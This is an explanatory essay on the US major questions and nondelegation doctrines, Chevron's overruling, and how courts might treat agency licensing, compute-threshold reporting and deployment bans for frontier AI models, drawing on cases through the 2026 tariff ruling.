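# The major questions doctrine, nondelegation and US agency power over frontier AI

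## How US agencies get their power, and the AI measures at issue

The major questions doctrine and the nondelegation doctrine are legal rules that limit the power of US federal agencies, such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Department of Commerce, which write and enforce most federal regulations. Courts apply the doctrines when someone harmed by an agency's action sues to overturn it. The best-known cases concerned coal plants, student loans and tariffs. The doctrines are also relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because most proposals for governing frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time, would put a federal agency in charge.

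The Constitution gives lawmaking power to Congress, so a federal agency can bind a private company only where a statute, a law passed by Congress, authorizes it to. For example, the FDA can keep a new drug off the market because a statute forbids the sale of new drugs without the agency's approval. If Congress repealed that statute, the FDA would lose this power, even though its scientists would have the same expertise. Under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 law on how agencies act and how courts review them, a court must set aside an agency action that goes beyond the agency's authority.

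An executive order adds nothing to that authority. It is an instruction from the President to officials, and it can direct how an agency uses a power it already has. The President does hold some powers directly from the Constitution, but the government conceded in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the February 2026 tariff case, that these include no inherent authority to impose tariffs in peacetime (reprinted in edited form in May and Myers (2026), *Modern Administrative Law, 2026 Supplement*). The case therefore depended on the wording of one statute. The same limit explains why the President's June 2026 order on frontier models set up only a voluntary review. A mandatory review would have needed an existing statute or a new law, according to Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, and courts would have blocked any attempt to impose one without either.

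A court hearing a challenge to an agency can therefore ask whether Congress granted the power the agency claims, and whether the Constitution allowed Congress to grant it.

The major questions doctrine concerns what power Congress has granted an agency. An agency that claims a power of vast economic and political significance must point to clear authorization from Congress, not just wording that could cover the power on a generous reading.

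Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not give its legislative power to anyone else. It may let an agency make rules if the statute contains an intelligible principle, meaning some guidance on how the agency should use the power.

If a court rules against an agency under the major questions doctrine because Congress never clearly granted the power, Congress can pass a clearer statute and the agency can try again. If the agency loses under the nondelegation doctrine because Congress gave away too much power, a clearer version of the same grant will not help, and Congress has to make more of the decisions itself. A drafter who worries only about the major questions doctrine may write the broadest and plainest grant possible, which is the kind most exposed to a nondelegation challenge.

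### From Chevron to Loper Bright

Most disputes about agency power are smaller than this and never reach either doctrine. They concern the ordinary meaning of a statute, and until 2024 agencies had an advantage in them because of *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984). In that case, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had allowed states to treat all the polluting devices in one industrial grouping as if they were under a single "bubble". The Supreme Court had to decide whether a bubble could be a "stationary source" under the Clean Air Act. It ruled for the EPA and set out a two-step test. A judge first asked whether Congress had directly addressed the issue and, if it had, followed what Congress said. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the judge had to accept the agency's reading as long as it was permissible, even if the judge would have read the statute differently.

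The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), one of a pair of cases about a fisheries rule. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for six justices, relied mainly on the text of the APA, which directs the reviewing court to "decide all relevant questions of law". The APA tells judges to defer to agencies' policy choices and findings of fact, but it has no such instruction for questions of law. *Chevron*'s defenders argued that when Congress leaves a statute ambiguous, it means the agency to resolve the ambiguity. Roberts called that presumption a fiction, writing that many ambiguities are accidents and that judges are trained to resolve them. Justice Kagan dissented. The decision changed less in practice than the headlines implied, at least in the Supreme Court, which had not deferred to an agency under *Chevron* since 2016. Earlier decisions that relied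 on *Chevron* also stand, as does *Chevron*'s own ruling on the bubble.

A judge now looks for the best reading of the statute, whoever it favours. The agency's own reading can still persuade the judge. It carries more weight if it is thorough, well reasoned and consistent over time, and especially if it dates from around the statute's enactment. An agency that first claims in 2026 that a decades-old statute covers AI training would have little history to support that reading.

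Loper Bright still leaves agencies more than the power to persuade, because sometimes the best reading of a statute is that Congress left the choice to the agency. Roberts explains in the majority opinion, as excerpted by May and Myers, that Congress may expressly delegate the job of defining a particular term, authorize rules to "fill up the details" of a scheme, or use an elastic word such as "reasonable" or "appropriate". The court then checks that the delegation is constitutional, determines its outer limits and makes sure that the agency reasoned its way to a decision within them.

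This difference is probably the part of Loper Bright that matters most to someone drafting an AI law. Suppose Congress imposed duties on developers of any "frontier model" and left the phrase undefined. Judges would decide what it means, case by case. If Congress instead ordered the Secretary of Commerce to define "frontier model" by regulation, courts would uphold the Secretary's definition unless it fell outside the statute's limits or lacked a reasoned basis.

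*Loper Bright* and the major questions doctrine both make it harder for agencies to defend their claims of authority. *Loper Bright* applies to every dispute over an agency's statutory authority, however minor, while the major questions doctrine applies only to extraordinary claims of power and requires the agency to show more to support them. The Court first made the doctrine its main ground for striking down a rule in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022).

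Suppose a law from the 1990s lets a department set "standards for the safe operation of computing facilities", and the department relies on it to require a licence before anyone trains a frontier model. Under Chevron, a judge who found the phrase ambiguous would have asked only whether the department's reading was permissible, and might well have said yes. Under Loper Bright alone, the judge decides whether the best reading of the phrase allows the department to require a licence. The department could still win that argument, perhaps narrowly. Under the major questions doctrine, having the slightly better reading would not be enough, because a power of this size needs clear authorization from Congress.

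On this account, the doctrine changes the result only where the agency has the better reading of the statute but the statute does not clearly authorize its action. The exact range of such cases is unknown because the justices disagree about how plain the authorization must be, and one of them regards the doctrine as little more than ordinary interpretation. The doctrine did not change the outcome in the tariff case. Roberts invoked it in a part of his opinion that a majority did not join, and Justice Gorsuch noted in his concurrence that other justices thought routine tools of interpretation led to the same result.

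### Licensing, a compute threshold and a deployment ban

How either doctrine applies depends on what the agency is trying to do. Three measures appear often in proposals for frontier models, and they require quite different amounts of agency power.

Licensing requires developers to get government permission before training or releasing a model. A licensing rule might bar anyone from training or releasing a frontier model without a licence from the Department of Commerce, which would grant one only if the developer showed, through tests the department prescribes, that the model is acceptably safe. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of the legal risks to AI regulation, calls this approval regulation and describes several points at which government could apply it. An agency could require permission to start training, to publish a model's weights (the numbers that make up the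 trained model) or to let customers use the model over the internet.

Proposals for approval regulation of AI are modeled on the regulation of older industries. The Federal Aviation Administration approves an aircraft's design and, separately, the manufacture of copies. The FDA follows a drug from laboratory work through clinical trials and review, then monitors it once it is on sale. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires separate permissions to build and run a reactor. The comparison is useful for engineering but a little misleading for law, because Congress gave each of these agencies authority over its industry by statute. Mark and Scher find that no agency has specific authority over the capabilities of AI models, and conclude that approval regulation would require new legislation.

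A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. It is counted in operations, which are single steps of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. For example, a developer that uses more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model might have to notify the Department of Commerce within 30 days and file the results of its safety tests.

A developer can estimate in advance whether a model will cross the line. Training operations come to roughly

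6 × parameters × training tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. The 6 is an approximation. Passing one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more. For a model with 10¹² parameters (a trillion) and 2 × 10¹³ training tokens (twenty trillion), the sum is

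6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶.

That is 20% above the threshold, so the duties apply. If the developer used 1.6 × 10¹³ tokens instead, the total would be 9.6 × 10²⁵ and the rule would not cover the model, even though it might be nearly as capable.

Even a numerical threshold requires someone to decide what counts toward it. Many models use only some of their parameters on each token, so a calculation based on all of them would overstate the work done. Developers also train a model further after the main run, and a rule could include or ignore those operations. Congress commonly leaves such details to an agency. It matters more who sets the threshold, because the threshold determines whom the law covers. Congress makes that decision itself if it writes 10²⁶ operations into the statute, but leaves it to the agency if the agency can choose the number and change it later.

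A rule could also be triggered by something other than compute. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, would vary its requirements with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The requirements include independent audits and reporting of safety incidents. Like the hypothetical rule, they would make developers disclose information and carry out tests, which is much less demanding than making them get permission.

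A deployment ban is a government order that a developer withhold a model from release or take it out of service. A rule might let the Secretary of Commerce issue such an order after finding that the model poses a serious risk to public safety. Senate negotiators worked on a draft of this type, which would impose a duty of care on AI companies and give the government power to block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. A narrower House bill, described in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies.

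A licensing rule and a power to ban deployment can both keep a model off the market. If the government does nothing, a developer that needs a licence has to wait, whereas one subject only to the power to ban can go ahead until the Secretary makes a finding and issues an order. Licensing therefore applies to every frontier developer at all times, while a ban may apply to a single company on one occasion. This difference matters to a court weighing how much power an agency has claimed, although an order against one widely used model could still cost a great deal of money.

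### Federal law in December 2026

As of early December 2026, no federal statute licenses frontier models. An agency that wanted to license them now would have to find the power in a law that Congress wrote for another purpose.

Voluntary arrangements take the place of a statute. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a safety commitment with the White House, built around independent audits and internal controls. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the result as continued self-regulation. Some observers think these arrangements are less voluntary than they sound. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) and the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* both call the administration's unpublished framework for reviewing new models a "de facto"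 licensing system. They may be right about the pressure on companies, but no law passed by Congress requires a licence.

Binding bills have made little progress. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Democrats then won both houses of Congress in the November elections, and an exit poll found that AI and data centers had weighed heavily with more than half of voters. But on December 1, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, judged it unclear what shape any AI legislation would take. President Trump's administration prefers light regulation, and Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that a bill would need to survive a veto. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house,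 so Democrats, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, would need about thirty Republican representatives and eleven Republican senators to join them.

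## When a question counts as major

A court applying the major questions doctrine to an AI measure would first decide whether the agency was claiming a major power. It would look for clear authorization from Congress only if the power was major.

The Supreme Court has no formula for the first step, deciding whether a question is major. In *West Virginia v. EPA*, Chief Justice Roberts reserved the doctrine for "extraordinary cases", in which the history, breadth, and economic and political significance of the claimed power give a judge reason to doubt that Congress meant to grant it. He took that description from earlier decisions, whose facts are still the best guide to what it means.

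### Six powers the Court rejected

Accounts of the doctrine often start with *FDA v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco* (2000). The FDA had statutory authority over "drugs" and "devices", and it reasoned that nicotine is a drug and a cigarette is a device for delivering it. On that basis it issued rules restricting the sale of tobacco to minors. The Court struck the rules down 5–4. It mentioned the tobacco industry's large role in the economy but relied more on history. The FDA had been telling Congress since 1914 that it had no authority over tobacco, and Congress had passed milder laws, such as labelling requirements. The claimed power also fitted the statute badly. The FDA has to keep unsafe products off the market, and no cigarette is safe, so the agency's reading pointed towards a complete ban.

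How much of this had to do with the question's importance is debatable. Levin (2024), in the critique *The Major Questions Doctrine*, notes that about nine tenths of the opinion was ordinary interpretation, and that the famous passage on "extraordinary cases" mostly repeated points the Court had already made.

In *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014), the Supreme Court reviewed the EPA's reading of "air pollutant" to include greenhouse gases in the part of the Clean Air Act that requires permits for large sources of pollution. Because so many buildings emit carbon dioxide, that reading would have covered hotels, schools and churches, and raised the number of sources needing an operating permit from fewer than 15,000 to about 6.1 million. The EPA tried to avoid this by raising the statute's thresholds for greenhouse gases from 100 or 250 tons a year to 100,000 tons. The Court held that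 the agency could not rewrite the thresholds, and it rejected the agency's claim to an "unheralded" power over a significant part of the economy.

The Court rejected the EPA's claim to authority over millions of small sources, but it let the agency regulate greenhouse gases from plants that already needed permits because of their other pollutants. Those plants accounted for about 83% of greenhouse gas emissions from stationary sources, while the EPA's own plan would have covered 86%.

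The Congressional Research Service's *The Supreme Court’s “Major Questions” Doctrine* (2022) describes two more cases, both from the COVID-19 pandemic. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may issue regulations "necessary to prevent the introduction, transmission, or spread of communicable diseases". It used this power to stop landlords evicting tenants for unpaid rent. In *Alabama Association of Realtors v. HHS* (2021), the Court noted that the moratorium covered at least 80% of the country, had an economic impact of tens of billions of dollars, and interfered in the landlord-tenant relationship, which states normally regulate. The CDC had never used the provision for anything close to this, and Congress had extended an earlier moratorium once but not again.

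The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) can issue an emergency standard when workers face "grave danger" from harmful agents or "new hazards". It used this power to order employers with at least 100 staff to require either vaccination or weekly tests, which affected about 84 million people. In *National Federation of Independent Business (NFIB) v. OSHA* (2022), the Court said that OSHA's authority covers the dangers of work, while people also catch COVID-19 at home, at school and at sporting events. It also found it telling that OSHA had never adopted such a public health rule in its half century of existence. Both pandemic decisions came on emergency applications, so formally the Court only predicted that the challengers would win.

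*West Virginia* concerned a Clean Air Act provision that tells the EPA to base limits for existing power plants on the "best system of emission reduction". The EPA had always based these limits on equipment or practices that a plant could adopt on site, such as a filter. The Clean Power Plan of 2015 set limits that no existing coal plant could meet that way. Owners would have had to generate less electricity, pay for cleaner generation elsewhere, or buy allowances. The EPA expected the plan to cost billions of dollars, close dozens of plants, and cut coal's share of US electricity from 38% in 2014 to 27% in 2030. The federal Energy Information Administration projected that the plan would reduce GDP by at least $1 trillion by 2040.

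Roberts also noted that the provision was a gap-filler that the EPA had used for only five categories of source since 1970, and that Congress had considered and rejected similar schemes several times. He added that the EPA had admitted, in a budget request, that understanding trends across the whole electricity system required expertise it had not traditionally needed.

The sixth case concerned a benefit. A 2003 law lets the Secretary of Education "waive or modify" the rules on student aid in a national emergency, and the Secretary tried to use it to cancel about $430 billion of debt. Some 43 million borrowers qualified, and 20 million of them would have owed nothing. Roberts (2023), in *Biden v. Nebraska*, observed that earlier uses of the law had been small, such as cutting the number of tax forms a borrower had to file. He put the cost at ten times the impact the Court had treated as significant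 in the eviction case. The government argued that the doctrine should apply only when an agency imposes burdens. The Court disagreed, because control over spending is among Congress's most important powers. The Court had already ruled against the Secretary on the ordinary meaning of "waive or modify", so the doctrine only reinforced the result.

### No single indicator decides a case

Six indicators recur in these opinions: economic size, political controversy, the novelty of the claimed power, an old or minor provision as its source, a mismatch with the agency's expertise, and intrusion on state law. *Gonzales v. Oregon* (2006) suggests that economic size is not necessary. The Attorney General claimed he could revoke a doctor's registration to prescribe controlled drugs if the doctor used them for assisted suicide, even in a state that allowed it. He lost, although the case was about medicine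 and morals and had little to do with money.

| Indicator | A case where it mattered | A case the government lost without it |
|---|---|---|
| Economic size | *Biden v. Nebraska*: $430 billion of debt | *Gonzales v. Oregon*: assisted suicide |
| Political controversy | *West Virginia*: Congress had rejected similar schemes | *Utility Air*: the Court stressed the number of small sources |
| Novelty of the power | *NFIB v. OSHA*: nothing like it in fifty years | None of the seven |
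| Old or minor provision | *West Virginia*: a rarely used gap-filler | *Biden v. Nebraska*: the main power in a 2003 law |
| Mismatch with expertise | *Alabama Realtors*: a health agency regulating housing | *Biden v. Nebraska*: the Education Department and student loans |
| Intrusion on state law | *Alabama Realtors*: landlords and tenants | *Biden v. Nebraska*: federal loans |

Novelty comes closest to being a necessary condition, since in all seven cases the government claimed a power it had never used in that way or on that scale. But it can hardly be sufficient, because agencies do new things all the time and the first use of any statute is new.

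The justices disagree about how the other indicators fit together. Under Gorsuch's concurrence in *West Virginia*, which Justice Alito joined, the doctrine seems to apply if the agency claims power over a matter of great political significance, or if it would regulate a significant portion of the economy or make private parties spend billions of dollars. It may also apply if the agency intrudes on an area of state law. Gorsuch leaves the age of the statute, the agency's past practice and its expertise to the second step, as evidence of whether Congress authorized the power. Roberts used the same kinds of facts at the first step, to show that the case was extraordinary.

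The difference between Gorsuch's list and Roberts's approach could matter a good deal for AI. If an agency had supervised AI developers for ten years and then issued a rule costing them $5 billion, the cost alone would trigger the doctrine under Gorsuch's list. Under Roberts's approach, however, the ten years of practice would be a reason not to call the question major.

Justice Kagan, dissenting in *West Virginia*, thought that a question's importance had never been a separate reason for ruling against an agency. The agencies in the earlier cases lost, she said, because they had acted outside their expertise and because their claims would have upset the rest of the statute. She wrote that Congress constantly gives agencies important decisions, often in broad language, because it cannot foresee every problem. Gorsuch replied that agencies had lost well inside their own fields. In 1897 the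 Court refused to let the Interstate Commerce Commission, which existed to regulate railroads, set railroad rates. The student loan decision, a year after *West Virginia*, also counts against Kagan's account, although she dissented in that case too.

Justice Barrett's concurrence in *Biden v. Nebraska* probably describes the Court's practice best. In her view, each additional indicator makes it less likely that Congress granted the power without saying so more plainly, so the doctrine is "not an on-off switch" that flips once enough factors are present. This is a sensible description of how judges reason, but it gives an agency's lawyers no threshold below which they can be sure the doctrine won't apply.

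### Large powers that survived

In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the EPA under President George W. Bush did not want to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars and argued that it lacked the power to do so. It cited *Brown & Williamson* and said Congress would not have granted so consequential a power in general terms. The Court disagreed by five votes to four, because the statute covers "any air pollutant" from new vehicles that may endanger public health or welfare and defines "air pollutant" very broadly.

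Car emissions are important too, so importance alone cannot explain why the tobacco rules failed. The majority in Massachusetts v. EPA reasoned that regulating tobacco would have led to a ban, whereas regulating emissions would only lead to cleaner cars. It also noted that the EPA, unlike the FDA, had no long record of denying its own authority and had claimed it in 1998.

*Biden v. Missouri* (2022) is an even closer comparison, because the Court decided it on the same day as the OSHA case. The Secretary of Health and Human Services had required hospitals and other facilities that take Medicare or Medicaid money to have their staff vaccinated. The rule covered about 10 million workers and went further than anything the Secretary had done before. Even so, Roberts and Justice Kavanaugh joined the three liberal justices to let the rule take effect. The statute lets the Secretary set conditions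 he finds necessary for the health and safety of patients. He had long used it to make hospitals control infections, and a rule to stop staff from infecting patients looked similar.

The OSHA rule covered eight times as many people, but the 10 million covered by the other rule is also a large number, and the agencies' past practices probably explain more of the difference in outcome. An agency seems safest when its new rule expands something it already does under one of its main statutory provisions.

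### A test without a definition

None of this defines "major". Levin calls the doctrine "unbounded" and suspects that its criteria will inevitably be arbitrary. Its defenders say that it protects Congress's exclusive power to make laws. In Levin's view, that principle gives no basis for treating major rules differently, because an agency that makes law without permission takes that power from Congress in small matters as well as large ones. Gorsuch, in answer, relies on an 1825 opinion by Chief Justice Marshall, who wrote that Congress must settle "important subjects" itself and may leave others to fill in the details. That supplies a reason for the distinction but doesn't establish where the line falls, and Gorsuch admits that people can debate what counts as important.

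The cases do not make clear how large an economic effect must be for a question to count as major. The eviction moratorium, at roughly $50 billion, is the smallest measure that the Court has both given a cost for and called vastly significant, while Gorsuch's list includes only the word "billions". The Congressional Research Service warned in 2022 that the lack of guidance would make it hard for Congress to draft statutes for problems it cannot yet foresee. Later opinions have added examples but no threshold.

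Brookings' *The Supreme Court's major questions doctrine and AI regulation* (2023), by two former officials of the Federal Communications Commission, predicts that every company that dislikes a rule will call its case extraordinary, and that a clearer standard may take decades to arrive, if it ever does. Meanwhile, investors will not know which rules will last. The former officials also raised the suspicion that the doctrine was a partisan device for striking down Democrats' policies. That suspicion is weaker now that Roberts has invoked the doctrine against President Trump's tariffs, although without a majority.

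Lower-court judges have disagreed about whether the doctrine applies to the same measure. When the Clean Power Plan was before the federal appeals court in Washington, two of the three judges saw no major question, because Congress and the courts had long recognized the EPA's authority over greenhouse gases from power plants. The third judge disagreed, and the Supreme Court sided with him. Appeals courts also split over President Biden's order that federal contractors have their workers vaccinated. The Eleventh Circuit applied the doctrine against the order in 2022. The Ninth Circuit held in 2023 that the doctrine does not apply to the President's own actions, but vacated that ruling after the mandate ended. These examples do not show how often judges disagree.

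### Enforcement actions and orders against one company

Most of the measures in these cases applied to a whole industry or a large part of the public. It is less clear that the doctrine applies if the government sues individual AI developers or issues orders to them.

Two legal scholars, Todd Phillips and Beau Baumann, argued in 2024 that the major questions doctrine should not apply to agency enforcement actions. Capozzi (2026), in *Agency Enforcement Proceedings and the Major Questions Doctrine*, sets out their case in order to rebut it. They argue that a rule binds the public with the force of law, so an agency that issues one on a doubtful reading of a statute is in effect legislating alone. In an enforcement action, they say, the agency only asks for existing law to be applied to one party, under a court's supervision. They also consider enforcement actions less major because they proceed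 case by case. Finally, they note that some statutes let private parties bring the same kind of suit, and that it would be awkward to ask in those suits whether an agency had overreached.

Capozzi, Missouri's solicitor general, replies that agencies often change the law by enforcing it. In 2021 the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) said that only Congress could really address exchanges for crypto assets. The SEC later sued crypto companies anyway, under securities laws from the 1930s. Capozzi argues that if the doctrine covered only rules, agencies would have a reason to avoid rulemaking, which involves advance notice and public comment, and to announce new policies in lawsuits that punish past conduct.

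He also cites precedents. The railroad case of 1897 began as an enforcement action. In *Kent v. Dulles* (1958), the Court read a broad statute narrowly to stop the State Department from denying one suspected Communist a passport. *Gonzales v. Oregon* concerned an announcement of how the Attorney General would enforce an existing law. These precedents support his argument less than Capozzi suggests. The first two are much older than the modern doctrine, Baumann denies that the railroad case belongs to it, and *Kent* rested on the freedom to travel.

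Capozzi's point about scope is more persuasive. Courts look at everything the agency could do under its reading of the statute, not just the action under challenge. In *West Virginia* the majority observed that the EPA's theory might let it force coal plants to stop generating altogether, which the EPA had not tried to do. In 1897 the Court considered the power to set railroad rates in general, although the case involved only certain railroads. A judge who reasons this way will reach the same answer whether the agency has issued a rule or sued one company.

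Two decisions from 2023 show how differently lower courts apply the doctrine. Tesla had made factory employees wear company uniforms instead of union T-shirts, and the National Labor Relations Board ruled against it. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, overturned the ruling, partly under the major questions doctrine, because the Board's reasoning would have made all company uniforms presumptively unlawful. In *FTC v. Kochava*, the Federal Trade Commission sued a data broker, and a federal judge in Idaho refused to apply the doctrine because the agency was "merely asking a court to interpret and apply a statute". A dress code has much lower stakes than $430 billion of debt, and it is hard to see why it raised a major question if Kochava's case did not.

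### Applying the indicators to the three measures

Suppose the Department of Commerce adopted each of the three measures today, under an old statute that does not mention AI.

Licensing would almost certainly count as major. The largest US technology companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centers, much of it for AI, and hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week. If annual investment is a round $500 billion, a licensing rule that delayed or deterred a tenth of it would match the $50 billion in the eviction case. Congress is debating AI but has not passed a licensing law, no agency has ever licensed AI models, and the agency would be relying on an old statutory provision.

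Two of the six indicators would be weaker. The Department already has a center that tests frontier models, so its lack of expertise would be less obvious than the CDC's in housing. California and some other states have laws on frontier developers, but AI, unlike tenancy, is not a traditional subject of state law.

The government could reasonably reply that only a few companies would need a licence, and that Kagan's point about broad language applies well to a technology that changes every few months. Even Gorsuch accepts that old statutes can sometimes cover situations nobody anticipated. But the Clean Power Plan also regulated a limited set of plants, and the Court considered its effects on everyone who uses electricity. Because the Department could refuse a licence, it would be deciding whether a product that much of the economy relies on may exist, which is close to what troubled the Court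 about cigarettes.

Brookings expects challenges even to a new agency that Congress had created to regulate AI. That is plausible under Gorsuch's list, since the economic and political stakes would be the same. But two of the indicators that counted most against the EPA would be absent, because the agency would be using a recent statute for its main purpose. The dispute would then be mostly about how clearly Congress had granted the authority.

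There is a good case that a reporting duty above a compute threshold, by contrast, is not major. Suppose twenty developers train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and each spends $5 million a year on notices and test reports. The total is $100 million a year, or one five-hundredth of the $50 billion in the eviction case, and the developers could still train and sell whatever they liked. Agencies routinely collect information from companies. President Biden imposed a reporting duty at the same threshold in 2023 under the Defense Production Act of 1950, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Reporting would not settle the political argument over whether to restrict AI, but would, if anything, give both sides better evidence.

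A developer would answer that the court must consider the whole power, not just its first use. If the statute allows a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, it presumably allows 10²³, which would cover far more companies. Computing also gets cheaper, so even a fixed threshold covers more developers each year. A duty to file test results could grow into a duty to run the tests the Department prefers, and then into pressure not to release a model that does badly. *Utility Air* supports the developer, because the Court rejected the EPA's reading of the statute even though the agency promised to regulate only the largest sources.

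That comparison has a weakness, because the Clean Air Act itself set the permit thresholds. On the EPA's reading, every source above them needed a permit, and the agency had to rewrite the statute to exempt the small ones. The Department would not have to rewrite a statute that lets it choose whom to question. The government should probably win this argument as long as the duty stays limited to reporting. Its position would weaken with each step towards controlling releases.

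A deployment ban is the hardest of the three to classify because the answer depends largely on the reason for the order. If the Secretary of Commerce orders one company to withdraw one model because the company lied about its test results, the order implies a modest power, and the government can compare it to the recall of a defective car. If the Secretary bans the model because it is too capable to be safe, the same reasoning would apply to every leading developer. A court that followed Capozzi would then treat the order much like a licensing rule, while one that followed Phillips and Baumann would see a dispute with one company, even if millions of customers lost a product they used every day.

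## What counts as clear authorization from Congress

In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the tariff case, the U.S. Supreme Court justices argued at length about how clearly Congress must authorize a major power. Seven of the nine wrote opinions. The six who ruled against President Trump disagreed about whether the major questions doctrine was the reason.

### The tariffs and the ruling

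The President relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). The Act allows a President who has declared a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad to "regulate" various transactions in foreign property, including "importation". In the text of the Act, sixteen words separate "regulate" from "importation". The list of powers does not include the words tariff, duty or tax, and no President had used the Act to impose a tariff before 2025.

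Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and the trade deficit. He put a tariff of 25% on most goods from Canada and Mexico and 10% on most goods from China, and later added a tariff of at least 10% on goods from every trading partner. He changed the rates often. Within days of announcing the second set of tariffs, he raised the new rate on Chinese goods from 34% to 84%, and the next day to 125%. Levin, the critic of the doctrine, writes in The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* that the government collected more than $200 billion from importers in all.

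On February 20, 2026, the Court held by six votes to three that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. It did so in *Trump v. V.O.S. Selections*, a companion case brought by five small businesses and twelve states. The decision is named after *Learning Resources*, but the Court ordered that case dismissed because the two businesses that brought it had sued in the wrong court.

Chief Justice Roberts wrote the main opinion, and Justices Gorsuch, Barrett, Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson joined the parts that interpret the statute. Roberts wrote that dictionaries define "regulate" very broadly, but the government could not name one statute in which a power to regulate includes a power to tax. The Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, may regulate securities trading, but the government conceded that the agency may not tax it. IEEPA also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress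 to tax, so the government's reading would have made part of the Act unconstitutional. The verbs next to "regulate", such as "block" and "prohibit", all concern controlling transactions, not raising money.

Only Gorsuch and Barrett joined the parts of Roberts's opinion that rely on the major questions doctrine. Roberts wrote there that the President had to point to clear authorization and could not. He observed that when Congress delegates power over tariffs, it uses words like "duty" and sets limits, such as a 15% cap and a 150-day deadline in one trade law. He also noted the government's projection that the tariffs would reduce the deficit by $4 trillion, about nine times the sum at stake in the student loan case.

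The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) explains that only the parts of the tariff ruling that a majority joined are binding precedent. The major questions doctrine does not depend on the other parts, because six justices voted to apply it in both *West Virginia v. EPA* and *Biden v. Nebraska*, which lower courts must still follow. The binding part of the tariff ruling has limited bearing on AI, because none of the three measures is a tax and the majority expressly declined to define what else a power to "regulate … importation" includes.

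### Three accounts of the doctrine

Gorsuch begins with Article I of the Constitution, which gives all federal legislative power to Congress. Officials who make policy under a statute are using power that belongs to Congress, much as an agent acts for a principal. He argues that courts have long read such grants narrowly. One example is a 1786 English case about the Company of Cutlers, to which Parliament had given broad authority over its members. The company seized some forks under a bylaw that let it search workshops for bad cutlery. The court ruled for the forks' owner because confiscation was an extraordinary power that Parliament had not expressly granted. Gorsuch finds the same principle in American cases about town charters, powers of attorney and railroad commissions.

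He also argues that officials who want more power will look for it in loosely worded statutes, and that if a court agrees with them, Congress may never get that power back, because the President can veto a bill that withdraws it. The legal scholars Amar and Mazzone (2026), in *The Future of the “Major Questions Doctrine” and Executive Power*, find this argument compelling, and Amar had made it in a brief in the case. Justice Kavanaugh, who dissented, answered that Congress has other ways to restrain a President, such as refusing money. Amar and Mazzone think those are clumsy and that a President could do a lot of damage before the next budget. But an overly narrow reading is also hard to correct, because Congress has to pass a new law to restore a power it had meant to grant, although the President will usually be happy to sign it.

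Gorsuch concludes that a court must reject a claim to extraordinary power unless Congress granted the power in clear terms, even if the government has the more natural reading of the statute. This makes the doctrine a clear-statement rule. He says it does not require particular words. Either "tariff" or "tax on imported goods" would have been enough, but "regulate" was too broad because it could describe almost anything a government does.

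Barrett agrees that Article I matters, but she treats it as part of the context in which people read a statute. She argues that readers interpret words using common sense, legal conventions and what they know about the structure of government. A reasonable reader knows that Congress makes the laws and therefore expects it to make the largest policy decisions itself. That reader will be sceptical if an agency claims that vague wording gave it the power to make one of those decisions. On this account, the doctrine describes part of how a court finds the most natural reading of a statute.

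Barrett's best-known example comes from her concurrence in *Biden v. Nebraska*. A parent hands a babysitter a credit card and tells her to make sure the kids have fun. The babysitter takes them to an amusement park for two days, with a night in a hotel. The trip fits the literal instruction, but Barrett thinks most people would say the parent had not authorized it. Context could change that answer even if the instruction were no more explicit. For example, the parent might have left tickets to the park on the counter, or this babysitter might have taken the children on such trips before.

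Kagan, joined by Sotomayor and Jackson, saw no need for the doctrine. She relied on the statute's words, their place in the wider scheme, and what common sense suggests about how Congress delegates. IEEPA pairs nine verbs with eleven kinds of transaction, making 99 possible powers, and she found that, apart from the one in dispute, none involves raising revenue. A quota or a quarantine would fit that list, but a tariff would not. The government's reading would also have let a President escape the limits in every other tariff law by identifying a foreign threat. All eight Presidents who held office between 1977 and 2024 had looked to other laws for power over tariffs.

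Kagan therefore thought ordinary interpretation settled the case. She had objected to the doctrine in the power plant and student loan cases because she thought it led the Court away from the best reading of the statutes. Jackson would also consult the congressional committee reports on IEEPA, which describe a power to control or freeze foreign property.

### How the justices answered one another

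Gorsuch accused Kagan of inconsistency. In her earlier dissents, he said, she had read phrases like "best system of emission reduction" to their full breadth, and "regulate" is at least as broad. He suspected that she was now applying the major questions doctrine under another name, since she relied on the novelty of the claimed power and on how Congress normally delegates. Kagan denied that she had converted to the doctrine. She said her method sometimes favours the government and sometimes doesn't because Congress writes different kinds of statutes.

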